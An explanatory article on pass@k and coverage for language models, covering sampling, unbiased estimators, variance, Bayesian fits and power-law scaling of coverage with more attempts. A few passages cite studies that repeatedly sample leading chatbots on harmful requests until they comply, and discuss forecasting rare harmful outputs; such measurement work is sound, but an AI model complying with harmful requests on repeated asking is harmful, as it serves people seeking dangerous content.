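# Pass@k and the coverage of good responses in samples from a language model

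## Sampling many responses and asking whether one is good

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k responses from a language model to the same prompt is good, averaged over a set of prompts. Researchers also call it coverage. They first used it for computer programs, where running tests shows whether an attempt works, and later for mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. A model that fails on most attempts may still produce a correct solution if it makes a hundred, and a score based on one attempt per prompt gives little sign of this.

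### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The decoder, the part of the software that picks the next token, usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*). A model and a prompt therefore define a probability distribution over complete responses. The number of possible responses is very large. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5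 × 10⁹³ different sequences of just twenty tokens.

Temperature is one of two settings that change the distribution the decoder draws from. It divides the scores before softmax, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, a temperature of 0.5 moves them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 moves them to about 0.67 and 0.33. Near zero, the decoder almost always takes the most probable token. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that people usually find a good temperature for their application by trial and error.

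Temperature never removes a token altogether, so a long text is likely to contain some improbable ones. In an example from *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a 3% chance of an implausible token at each step makes at least one such token practically certain over 500 steps. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, excludes the least probable tokens. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from that set. If four candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and p is 0.9, only the first three can be drawn.

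The decoder samples tokens at random, so two runs on the same prompt soon diverge, and an early difference affects everything after it. Hydari and Iqbal also list causes other than random sampling, such as the way a server groups requests into batches. The definitions below ignore these other causes and treat the responses as independent draws from one fixed distribution. That distribution depends on the model, the prompt format and the sampling settings, so changing any of them can change the results.

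### Models, graders and selection

Developers pretrain a language model by training it to predict the next token in a large body of text. Everything they do to it afterwards is post-training. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, distinguishes three kinds: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches form; preference tuning, which trains against a learned judge; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model generates responses to a prompt, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable.

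The base model is the model before the selection or training step under study, and it may already have been fine-tuned. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR-trained models with their starting points. These were pretrained models in the mathematics experiments, but in the code and image experiments they were mostly instruction-tuned models, which had already been fine-tuned to follow requests.

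A verifier is a check that marks a response right or wrong, such as a proof checker, a test suite or an answer key. A reward model is a trained model that scores responses, and its scores are an imperfect measure of their quality. Researchers do not always distinguish the two terms. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained models to estimate whether a solution was correct and called them verifiers, but they are reward models by the definitions used here.

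The simplest way to use a grader is best-of-N, which draws N responses, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. If the grader is a verifier that never errs, best-of-N succeeds whenever at least one of the N responses is good, so its success rate equals pass@N. With any worse grader, pass@N is only an upper bound on the success rate.

### Two models with the same pass@1

Each prompt has a success probability, p, which is the chance that one sampled response to it is good. Averaging p over a set of prompts gives pass@1, the average quality of a single sample. Pass@k is the average, over the same prompts, of the chance that at least one of k independent responses is good.

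Suppose model A has a success probability of 0.2 on each of 100 prompts, while model B always succeeds on 20 of the prompts and never on the other 80. Both have a pass@1 of 20%. If we sample ten responses to each prompt, model A fails on all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so its pass@10 is about 89%. Model B's pass@10 is still 20%, because extra responses don't change which prompts it succeeds on. With twenty responses per prompt, model A reaches about 99% and model B remains at 20%.

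If each prompt gets one attempt and nobody checks the answer, the two models do equally well on average, but B is the better choice because its successes are predictable. A user who learns which kinds of request B handles can rely on it for those and go elsewhere for the rest. Model A gives a bad answer four times in five on every kind of request, and the user can't tell from the prompt when it will. With a reliable checker, A is the better choice, because someone who can test ten responses and keep one that works gets far more out of it. Without a checker, the extra responses don't help, since picking one of A's ten at random still succeeds 20% of the time.

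Real models fall between A and B, with success probabilities that vary widely across prompts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems on which one model had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A single attempt will usually solve the first. Ten attempts have about an 85% chance of solving the second but only a 5% chance of solving the third. Even a hundred attempts have only about a 39% chance of solving the third.

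### Where the metric came from

Pass@k comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a description. Evaluations had often compared the generated code with a reference solution, which penalises correct programs that are written differently. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, ran the programs against test cases instead. Their system translated pseudocode into C++. It produced a list of candidate translations for each line, then searched combinations of candidates, most probable first, for a program that compiled and passed the tests available to it. They measured "success rate at B", the share of cases in which the system found a program within B trials that passed both these tests and a set of hidden ones. Allowing 100 trials raised the rate from about 25% to 44.7%. The trials were not independent samples, because the system worked down a ranked list and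 used compiler errors to guide the search.

Two years later Chen and colleagues credited the metric to that work and gave it its now-standard form, which uses independent samples and a formula for estimating pass@k from them. Their paper introduced Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. For one of the smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps when k is large because only one of them has to pass.

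The same experiments gave an early measurement of how much performance is lost without a verifier. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and 77.5% when unit tests could select from 100 samples. A programmer using autocomplete has no unit tests available, so the researchers also tried returning the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model. This raised the share of problems solved from 37.7% to 44.5%, about a sixth of the increase achieved with unit tests.

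*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) distinguishes the number of samples from the number of submissions. Programming contests penalise wrong submissions, so contestants cannot submit thousands of programs. For each problem, AlphaCode generated a very large number of programs, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted at most ten. The metric 10@k is the share of problems solved with ten submissions chosen from k samples. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct, so it is the upper limit on what any filter could achieve.

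By then, Cobbe and colleagues had applied the idea to grade-school math word problems, using a measure they called test@N, the percentage of problems solved at least once in N guesses. With prolonged fine-tuning, test@1 kept improving but test@100 soon got worse. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on the Minerva models, compares pass@k with majority voting, which returns the most common final answer among the samples and needs no verifier. On MATH, a set of harder problems, voting levelled off early, reaching 97% of its eventual accuracy by 64 samples, while pass@k kept rising. Voting probably levelled off because more samples only make it clearer which answer is most common, and for some problems that answer is wrong.

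These early studies mostly used pass@k to describe what a system could deliver with enough attempts and a good enough filter. Later work used it to study the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared an instruction-tuned model with the same model after reinforcement learning and found better majority-vote accuracy but no better pass@k. It concluded that training had made correct answers more prominent among those the model already gave, without adding to its fundamental capabilities. Yue and colleagues applied the metric to every kind of task with verifiable rewards, treating pass@k at large k as the boundary of what a model can solve. Researchers dispute whether RLVR moves that boundary, and later papers, including *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), use whole pass@k curves to argue about it.

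### Other meanings of coverage

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made "coverage" a common name for this quantity. The paper defines coverage as the fraction of problems that at least one generated sample solves, and pairs it with precision, the ability to identify the correct samples in the collection. In this report, "coverage" alone has the paper's meaning. It can be confused with other common uses of the word, such as test coverage in programming, which is how thoroughly a test suite exercises a program and is a property of the verifier, not the model.

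Two theoretical uses lie closer to pass@k. Both compare the base model with some better policy, a policy being any rule that assigns probabilities to responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define what is often called the coverage coefficient. For a prompt x it is

$$C^{\pi^\star}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\star(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

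where π_ref is the base model and π* is the better policy. In words, draw responses from the better policy and average the ratio between the probability it gives them and the probability the base model gives them. A small coefficient is good. It means the base model already produces the better policy's responses fairly often.

Suppose the better policy is model A restricted to its good responses, with the probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Good responses made up a fifth of A's output, so each is now five times as probable as before and the coefficient is 5. If a model's success probability is p, the coefficient for a policy built this way is 1/p, which is also the average number of draws needed to get the first good response. On the 80 prompts where model B always fails, any policy that succeeds must use responses to which B gives zero probability, so the coefficient is infinite.

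A few extreme responses can make an average of ratios large. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the coverage profile, which is the share of a target distribution's responses that the model makes at least N times less likely than the target does. Lower is better here too, unlike with pass@k. If the target always succeeds and is built from each model's own good responses wherever the model has any, then at N = 10 model A's profile is 0, because none of its ratios exceeds 5. Model B's is 0.8, because there are 80 prompts it never solves.

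These quantities matter for selection-based alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by choosing among its own sampled responses, with or without then training on the chosen ones. Selection by itself can return only what the model has produced. With unlimited samples this is hardly a restriction because, as Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every sequence some probability would eventually solve every problem. Yue and colleagues note that the same is true of drawing tokens uniformly at random from the dictionary. Top-p sampling removes this guarantee because it gives some sequences a probability of exactly zero. In practice, the number of samples is always limited, and few tasks have a verifier that never errs. The central question is how much selection can improve a model with an affordable number of samples and a grader that people could actually build.

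## Calculating pass@k from a finite set of samples

An evaluator can't directly observe a model's success probability on a prompt, so they sample responses, count the good ones, and estimate pass@k from the count. Two common mistakes in doing this both arise because pass@k is not a linear function of the success probability.

### When the success probability is known

Take one prompt with success probability p. A single response fails with probability 1 − p. If k responses are independent of one another, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is good is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For m prompts with success probabilities p₁ to pₘ, pass@k is the average of these chances, which Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, define prompt by prompt in the same way:

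$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Averaging the success probabilities across prompts before applying the formula overestimates pass@k unless all the prompts are equally hard, because the curve of pass@k against the success probability p flattens as p rises. With k = 10, raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 24 percentage points to the chance of a success, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 adds only 8. If two prompts both have a success probability of 0.2, their average pass@10 is 89%. Changing the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.3 keeps the average pass@1 at 20% but lowers the average pass@10 to 81%. With probabilities of 0 and 0.4, average pass@1 is still 20%, but average pass@10 is 50%.

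A curve that bends this way is concave. Its second derivative, −k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k−2), is never positive, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. For a given pass@1, this puts pass@k between two limits:

$$\text{pass@}1 \;\le\; \text{pass@}k \;\le\; 1-(1-\text{pass@}1)^k.$$

In the earlier example, Model A's coverage is at the upper limit because its success probability was the same on every prompt, while Model B's is at the lower limit because it either always or never succeeded on a given prompt. Between these limits, coverage falls as the success probabilities spread out around the same average. For k = 2, coverage is below the upper limit by exactly the variance of these probabilities.

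For a given pass@1, pass@k can be much lower when prompts differ in difficulty. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, to sample 64 responses to each of 1,024 reasoning prompts. Pass@1 was 18.4% and pass@64 was 80.4%. If every prompt had been equally hard, that pass@1 would have meant a pass@64 above 99.99%. Instead, about a fifth of the prompts had no correct response among the 64.

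### The unbiased estimator

Now suppose that p is unknown, and that c of n sampled responses to a prompt are good. The obvious method is to use c/n as the success probability, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate. Chen and colleagues showed that it is too low on average and used a different formula:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad k \le n.$$

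Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n. Of these choices, $\binom{n-c}{k}$ contain only failures, so the fraction is the chance that k responses drawn at random from the sample without replacement are all failures. If there are fewer than k failures, every choice includes a success and the estimate is 1.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. Any k of the n responses are k independent attempts, so each set of k has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only failures. The fraction of sets that contain only failures is an average over all the sets, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k.

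Computing the fraction directly involves enormous numbers. With 10,000 samples and k = 5,000, the denominator has more than 3,000 digits, far beyond what ordinary computer arithmetic can hold. Most of the factors cancel, which leaves a product of c terms between 0 and 1:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right), \qquad n-c \ge k.$$

*HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for code that describes hardware, gives this version as a two-line program, with a separate rule that returns 1 when fewer than k samples fail.

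When n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten responses. In 56 of these, all five responses are failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778. The product, 1 − (4/9)(1/2), gives the same answer. The plug-in value is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.672.

The plug-in value of 0.672 is exactly right if the success probability p is 0.2, but the evaluator doesn't know p, and another ten samples could easily have contained one success or three. If p is 0.2 and we repeat the experiment many times, the unbiased estimates average 0.672, while the plug-in estimates average only 0.594. The plug-in average is too low because the estimate is a concave function of the number of successes, so one success too few lowers it by more than one too many raises it.

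Chen and colleagues also explain the bias by observing that the plug-in formula amounts to drawing k responses from the pool with replacement. The same failed response can then be drawn twice, which adds no new chance of success. The bias shrinks as n grows, but they found that some of it remained even when n was more than five times k. A model can therefore seem to improve merely because someone sampled it more. In practice, n varies a good deal. *PythonSaga* (2024), a benchmark of Python problems, notes that the evaluation of the code model StarCoder used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models reached through a paid interface. With the unbiased estimator, such a difference affects the noise in the scores but not their expected value.

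### Why k should be well below n

An evaluator could also draw exactly k responses and record whether any of them is good. This is the same estimator with n = k, and it is unbiased too. But it scores each prompt as 0 or 1, so a prompt with one good response counts the same as a prompt with fifty.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the exact variance of the estimator for one prompt:

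$$\sum_{r=1}^{k} w_r\left[(1-p)^{2k-r}-(1-p)^{2k}\right].$$

The weight $w_r$ is the probability that two sets of k responses, each picked at random from the n, share exactly r responses. It equals $\binom{n-k}{k-r}\binom{k}{r}$ divided by $\binom{n}{k}$. Sets that overlap heavily tend to succeed or fail together, so averaging over them removes little noise. When n is much larger than k, most pairs of sets overlap only slightly, and averaging removes more. For p = 0.2 and k = 5, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.47 with n = 5, 0.29 with n = 10 and 0.12 with n = 50.

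Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and reported pass@k only for k up to 100. Dong and colleagues used k = n = 64, but they had 1,024 prompts, so the noise on single prompts largely averaged out. The standard error of their 80.4% is about 1.2 percentage points. With the same procedure on a thirty-question mathematics contest, it would be about 7 points.

### What zero successes show

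When none of the n samples is correct (c = 0), the estimate is 0 for every k up to n, though the success probability p may still be above zero. A prompt with p = 0.01 has a 37% chance of yielding no success in 100 samples. In a benchmark of 100 such prompts, about 37 would look unsolvable. About 37 would look unsolvable in a second run too, but most of them would be different prompts.

If all n samples fail, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success probability p is the value at which n straight failures would still occur 5% of the time. It solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and is close to 3/n when n is large, so the limit is about 3% after 100 failures and 1.5% after 200. Brown and colleagues found that no model in the Pythia family solved a single problem from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, in 10,000 attempts at each. That puts the limit for any one problem at about 0.03%.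 A success probability of 0.03% would mean a pass@100 of only 3%, but a pass@1,000 of 26% and a pass@10,000 of 95%. A run of n failures therefore limits pass@k tightly when k is far below n, but very little when k is near n or above it.

How an evaluator treats problems with no observed success can change the pass@k estimate. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, reanalysed the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues had released for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On CodeContests, 87 of the 140 problems had no successful sample. Treating the observed frequencies as the true success probabilities gives a pass@1,000 of 28.7%. A standard correction, which adds half a success and half a failure to each problem's count, gives 32.2%. We can't tell from these samples which estimate is right, because they differ mostly in the success probability they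 assign to the problems with no observed success.

### Uncertainty from prompts and from samples

A pass@k score is uncertain for two reasons. The model might have produced different responses to these prompts, and the benchmark might have contained different prompts. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two. For pass@1, with n samples on each of m prompts drawn at random from a larger population, the variance of the score is

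$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{m}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{nm}.$$

The first term comes from differences between prompts, and drawing more samples per prompt doesn't reduce it. The second comes from sampling noise. The same split holds for pass@k, with p replaced by each prompt's chance of at least one success in k attempts, and p(1 − p)/n replaced by the variance formula given earlier.

In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu obtained a mean score of 0.48 with a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct figure. The standard error from sampling noise alone was 0.020, which is the right figure for someone who wants to know only how the model does on those 20 tasks. Most people who read a benchmark score want to know how the model does on tasks of that kind in general,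 and for them adding tasks usually helps more than adding attempts at each task.

A comparison of two models should use the difference on each prompt, since a hard prompt tends to be hard for both. Milletarì and Kundu tested two versions of a model on 104 booking tasks. The mean success rates were 0.534 and 0.627, with standard errors of 0.033 and 0.035, so the two 95% intervals overlap. But the standard error of the mean per-task difference was 0.011, less than an eighth of the 0.093 gap.

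The variance formula depends on the true p, which evaluators replace with c/n. If all the samples fail or all succeed, the estimated standard error is zero, even though the evaluator is far from certain. When k = n, Singh and Singh use the Clopper–Pearson method to compute an exact confidence interval for the share of prompts with no success. This interval never has zero width, and it accounts for both sources of uncertainty if the prompts are drawn at random.

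### Bayesian and beta-binomial estimates

Another approach is to start from a prior, a distribution that describes which success probabilities are plausible before any sampling, and update it with the counts. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) recommends this as a replacement for pass@k. It starts from a prior in which every success probability is equally likely, so c successes in n samples give an estimate of (c + 1)/(n + 2). It also reports a credible interval, a range that contains the true average with a stated probability, and advises against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. These intervals describe a fixed set of questions. The overlap rule would have missed the clear difference on the booking tasks if the intervals had also covered variation between prompts.

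Hariri and colleagues ranked eleven models on four mathematics contests, with up to 80 attempts per question. On one contest, the Bayesian ranking settled into its final order after about 27 attempts on average, against about 49 for rankings by pass@k with k of 2, 4 or 8. On two others, the pass@k rankings often never settled. However, the reference ranking was the order by average accuracy over all 80 attempts, which is the order by pass@1. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pass@k is a noisy way to rank models by the quality of a single response, but weaker evidence against using it to measure coverage, where the true order of two models can differ from their order by pass@1.

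A flat prior is also a poor basis for estimating coverage. For a prompt with no successes in ten samples, it implies an expected pass@5 of 31%, which is far too high for a benchmark with many very hard prompts.

Kazdan and colleagues learn the distribution from the data instead. They assume that success probabilities across prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the parameters that make the observed counts most likely. They then estimate pass@k by averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. Because this beta-binomial model allows a different n for each prompt, an evaluator can draw most of the samples for the hard prompts. The model is mainly meant for extrapolating to k larger than n, where the unbiased estimator doesn't exist.

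The method's accuracy depends on how well the curve fits. Singh and Singh found a poor fit for Llama-3-70B-Instruct's results on 127 grade-school problems. The model solved each of 126 problems in more than a fifth of its attempts but the remaining one in only 13 of 10,000, a pattern no beta curve can match. A fit to 64 samples per problem predicted a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 at k = 1,000, while the estimate from the 10,000 samples was about 2 in 1,000.

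### What counts as an attempt

All these formulas assume that the attempts are independent and share one success probability, p. Kazdan and colleagues point out that this excludes methods in which a model reflects on its earlier answer or repairs a program after seeing the error message, since each attempt then depends on the one before. It also excludes changing the settings partway through. Singh and Singh add that p depends on the scoring procedure, so changing the rule for extracting the answer changes the quantity being estimated.

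A single attempt can span many turns. When Brown and colleagues tested a model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, each attempt was an entire session of navigating and editing a codebase. They could apply pass@k because each session started afresh. If files from one session remain in the next, the attempts are no longer independent.

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) criticise evaluations of coding agents that count unit tests as samples. These evaluations take a single program, set n to the number of unit tests and c to the number it passes, and put both into the estimator. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, even though both programs failed. The tests are several checks on one attempt, so the correct values in each case are n = 1 and c = 0.

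Jiang and colleagues report that the mistake inflated scores by 0.85 to 0.97, but those figures come from simulated submissions and don't show how far any published score is off. A small trial on real software bugs shows the underlying confusion better. An agent's programs passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but fixed only one bug out of five. Jiang and colleagues call the corrected measure "reliability@k", which is an unfortunate name because the measure is ordinary pass@k and still needs only one success in k attempts.

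A report of pass@k should state:

- the model, prompt format, temperature, top-p and length limit, and how the evaluator extracted and checked answers;
- what counts as one attempt, and whether each attempt started from the same state;
- the number of prompts, the number of samples n for each, and the estimator;
- pass@1 alongside pass@k, and how many prompts had no success;
- an interval, and whether it applies to these prompts only or to a wider population;
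- which figures, if any, are forecasts for k larger than n, and the model behind them.

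## How coverage grows as more samples are drawn

Coverage never falls as k grows, because an extra attempt can't undo an earlier success. How fast it rises depends mostly on how many of the problems are very hard for the model.

### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

Most later work starts from measurements that Brown and colleagues published in 2024. They used five tasks: grade-school word problems from GSM8K, harder problems from MATH, a formal version of some MATH problems (MiniF2F-MATH) in which the proof checker Lean verifies each answer, programming problems from CodeContests, and software bugs from SWE-bench Lite. On the first four, they drew 10,000 responses per problem from two instruction-tuned Llama-3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Attempts at software bugs take much longer, so they drew only 250 per bug, from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

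Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. Some of the largest relative gains came from small models. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, although a MATH response counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. The Pythia models never solved a CodeContests problem. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training data contained too little code. Achieving any of these success rates in practice requires a way to pick out the correct response. Selection by majority voting and by a reward model both stopped improving at around 100 samples.

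Brown and colleagues fitted the curves with

$$c \approx \exp(a k^{b}),$$

where c is coverage and both a and b are negative. At k = 1 the formula gives exp(a), so a is the logarithm of pass@1, and b determines how quickly coverage approaches 100%. A curve through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. If it continued to hold, coverage would reach 70% after 2,500 attempts and 80% after 25,000. Over a limited range such a curve looks much like a straight line when k is on a logarithmic scale, so people often describe coverage as growing with the logarithm of the number of samples.

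The formula fits most of the curves well but some badly, most obviously the one for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH. Models from the same family have curves of similar shape, shifted sideways on the logarithmic scale. If one model in a family needs ten times as many samples as another to reach 20% coverage, it also needs about ten times as many to reach 50%.

Coverage can also grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of samples. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) describes this pattern in 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Coverage seemed to level off below 50%, but that level applies only to GPT-5 at one setting, and 32 runs are too few to distinguish a real ceiling from slow growth.

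### Why the average improves more slowly than any single problem

On a single problem, the chance of k straight failures, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially as k grows. With p = 1/3, it is 1.7% after ten attempts and almost zero after a hundred. In the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted, the unsolved share of the benchmark falls much more slowly. When coverage is near 100%, −log c is almost equal to 1 − c, so the formula implies that the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to k^b. This is a power law, so every tenfold increase in k reduces the unsolved share by the same factor.

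Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked how both could be true. They studied Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and repeated attempts to get leading chatbots to comply with 159 harmful requests. The decline was exponential for each individual problem or request, as expected from the formula, but the average across problems or requests usually followed a power law.

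The explanation is that the problems differ greatly in difficulty. By the time k is large, the model has solved nearly all the easy ones, and those left mostly have success probabilities of about 1/k or less. The average therefore falls only as fast as the supply of such problems runs out. Suppose that near zero the density of success probabilities is $Cp^{b-1}$, where C and b are positive constants. (This b is the exponent from the fitted curve with its sign reversed.) For large k, only small values of p matter, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the unsolved share is approximately

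$$\int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,C p^{b-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}.$$

Substituting z = kp takes the factor k^(−b) outside the integral and leaves the gamma function Γ(b), which doesn't depend on k. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this result. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so if the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density must behave like p^(b−1) near zero.

Suppose a benchmark's success probabilities follow a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution. The density is 1/(2√p), so b is 0.5, and the share of problems with a success probability below x is √x. A tenth of the problems have a success probability below 1%, and a hundredth have one below 0.01%. Pass@1 is 33%. The table compares this benchmark with one where every problem has a success probability of exactly 1/3.

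| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, Beta(0.5, 1) | Unsolved, every p = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 8.8% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.89% | practically 0 |

At k = 100, about 84% of the unsolved share comes from the 10% of problems with success probabilities below 1%. Halving the unsolved share takes four times as many samples from any point on the curve. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that the general factor is 2^(1/b), which becomes very large when b is small.

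Measured exponents are usually well below 1. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) had already used a beta distribution of difficulty to explain the curves of Brown and colleagues, and found exponents of around 0.35, at which halving the unsolved share takes about seven times as many samples. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) estimates 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B on the Python problems of HumanEval but only 0.12 for the SWE-bench Lite attempts, at which halving takes more than 300 times as many. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, December 2026) reported 0.39 for a recent open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on SWE-bench Verified, another selection of software bugs. The benchmarks, ranges of k and fitting methods all differ, so the gap between 0.12 and 0.39 doesn't show how much models have improved.

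A good fit to the average curve doesn't establish the cause. Levi also tried a version in which all problems are equally hard but successive attempts are correlated, so that k attempts help less than k independent ones would, and it fitted the same curves well at large k. But the evidence for unequal difficulty is much stronger, because Brown and colleagues drew their attempts independently, and Schaeffer and colleagues measured success rates on individual problems and found the spread that unequal difficulty requires.

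The same reasoning explains some exceptions. In the experiments with harmful requests, Llama 3 8B's resistance fell faster than any power law. It had complied with every request at least once within the sampling budget, so there was no group of requests with extremely low success probabilities to slow the average decline. Every finite benchmark eventually behaves this way if all its success probabilities are above zero. After enough attempts, the unsolved share falls exponentially at the hardest problem's rate, so a power law can only describe part of the curve.

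We don't know why so many benchmarks have roughly the spread of difficulty that produces a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that designers aim for a mix of easy and hard problems, and that researchers are more likely to publish a curve if it follows a power law. If the second suggestion is right, power laws are less common than they appear in the literature.

### Forecasting coverage from fewer samples

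A developer may want to know how often a model will produce a rare harmful response once millions of people use it, but can't draw millions of samples per prompt to find out. Any estimate of pass@k for k larger than n, the number of samples drawn per problem, is a forecast that depends on an assumption about how coverage grows with k.

One common method fits a straight line to the logarithm of coverage against the logarithm of k. Kazdan and colleagues show that this method often forecasts coverage above 100%, since the line rises without limit. The method also treats the estimates at different values of k as independent and equally precise, though they come from the same samples and their precision varies with k. The exponential formula of Brown and colleagues can't exceed 100%, but any curve fitted at small k can be inaccurate at larger k because the slope may change.

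Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. Ninety have success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other ten have a success probability of 0.0001. The unsolved share falls from 55% at k = 1 to 18% at k = 10. A power law through these two points predicts 2% at k = 1,000, but the true figure is 9%. Almost all of that 9% comes from the ten hard problems, which had little effect on the slope at the start.

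Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit the distribution of success probabilities and calculate coverage at any k from it. Problems with success probabilities below 1/n usually show no success in n samples, so their individual probabilities are unknown, but the method uses their number to choose a distribution that puts about the right share of problems in that range. In tests on artificial data with a known exponent, its relative error was about a tenth that of a straight-line fit, and it needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples for the same accuracy.

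Kazdan and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later found that this method underestimates coverage at large k. It gives too much weight to very hard problems because it sorts the observed success rates into bins before fitting. Their beta-binomial model avoids this by using the counts themselves. To concentrate on hard problems, they give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Knowing whether an easy problem has a success probability of 0.25 or 0.75 is useless for forecasting pass@1,000, since the model will almost certainly solve it either way. For a simpler estimator, they derive an ideal allocation that gives the most samples to problems with success probabilities near 1/(2k), or 0.0005 when k is 1,000.

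They tested the method on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts each. With small sampling budgets, its forecasts for k up to 1,000 were more accurate than those of both older methods. The method still depends on a beta distribution describing the benchmark reasonably well, and the grade-school problems that Singh and Singh examined show that a single unusually hard problem can make the fit poor.

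A better fitting method can't recover information that the samples don't contain. In the 100-problem example, suppose the evaluator draws 100 samples per problem, which makes 1,000 attempts at the ten hard ones. If each of these attempts succeeds with probability 0.0001, there is a 90% chance that all 1,000 fail. The results then look the same as they would if the success probability were zero. But at k = 100,000, coverage is almost 100% if the probability is 0.0001 and 90% if it is zero. *When More Sampling Hurts* states the general rule that if a share π₀ of the problems has a success probability of zero, coverage can never exceed 1 − π₀.

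A beta distribution gives no weight to a success probability of exactly zero, so a beta-binomial forecast eventually approaches 100%, whatever the data. Levi's model avoids this by multiplying the curve by a maximum coverage, which may be below 100%. However, this maximum is hard to estimate until the curve begins to level off.

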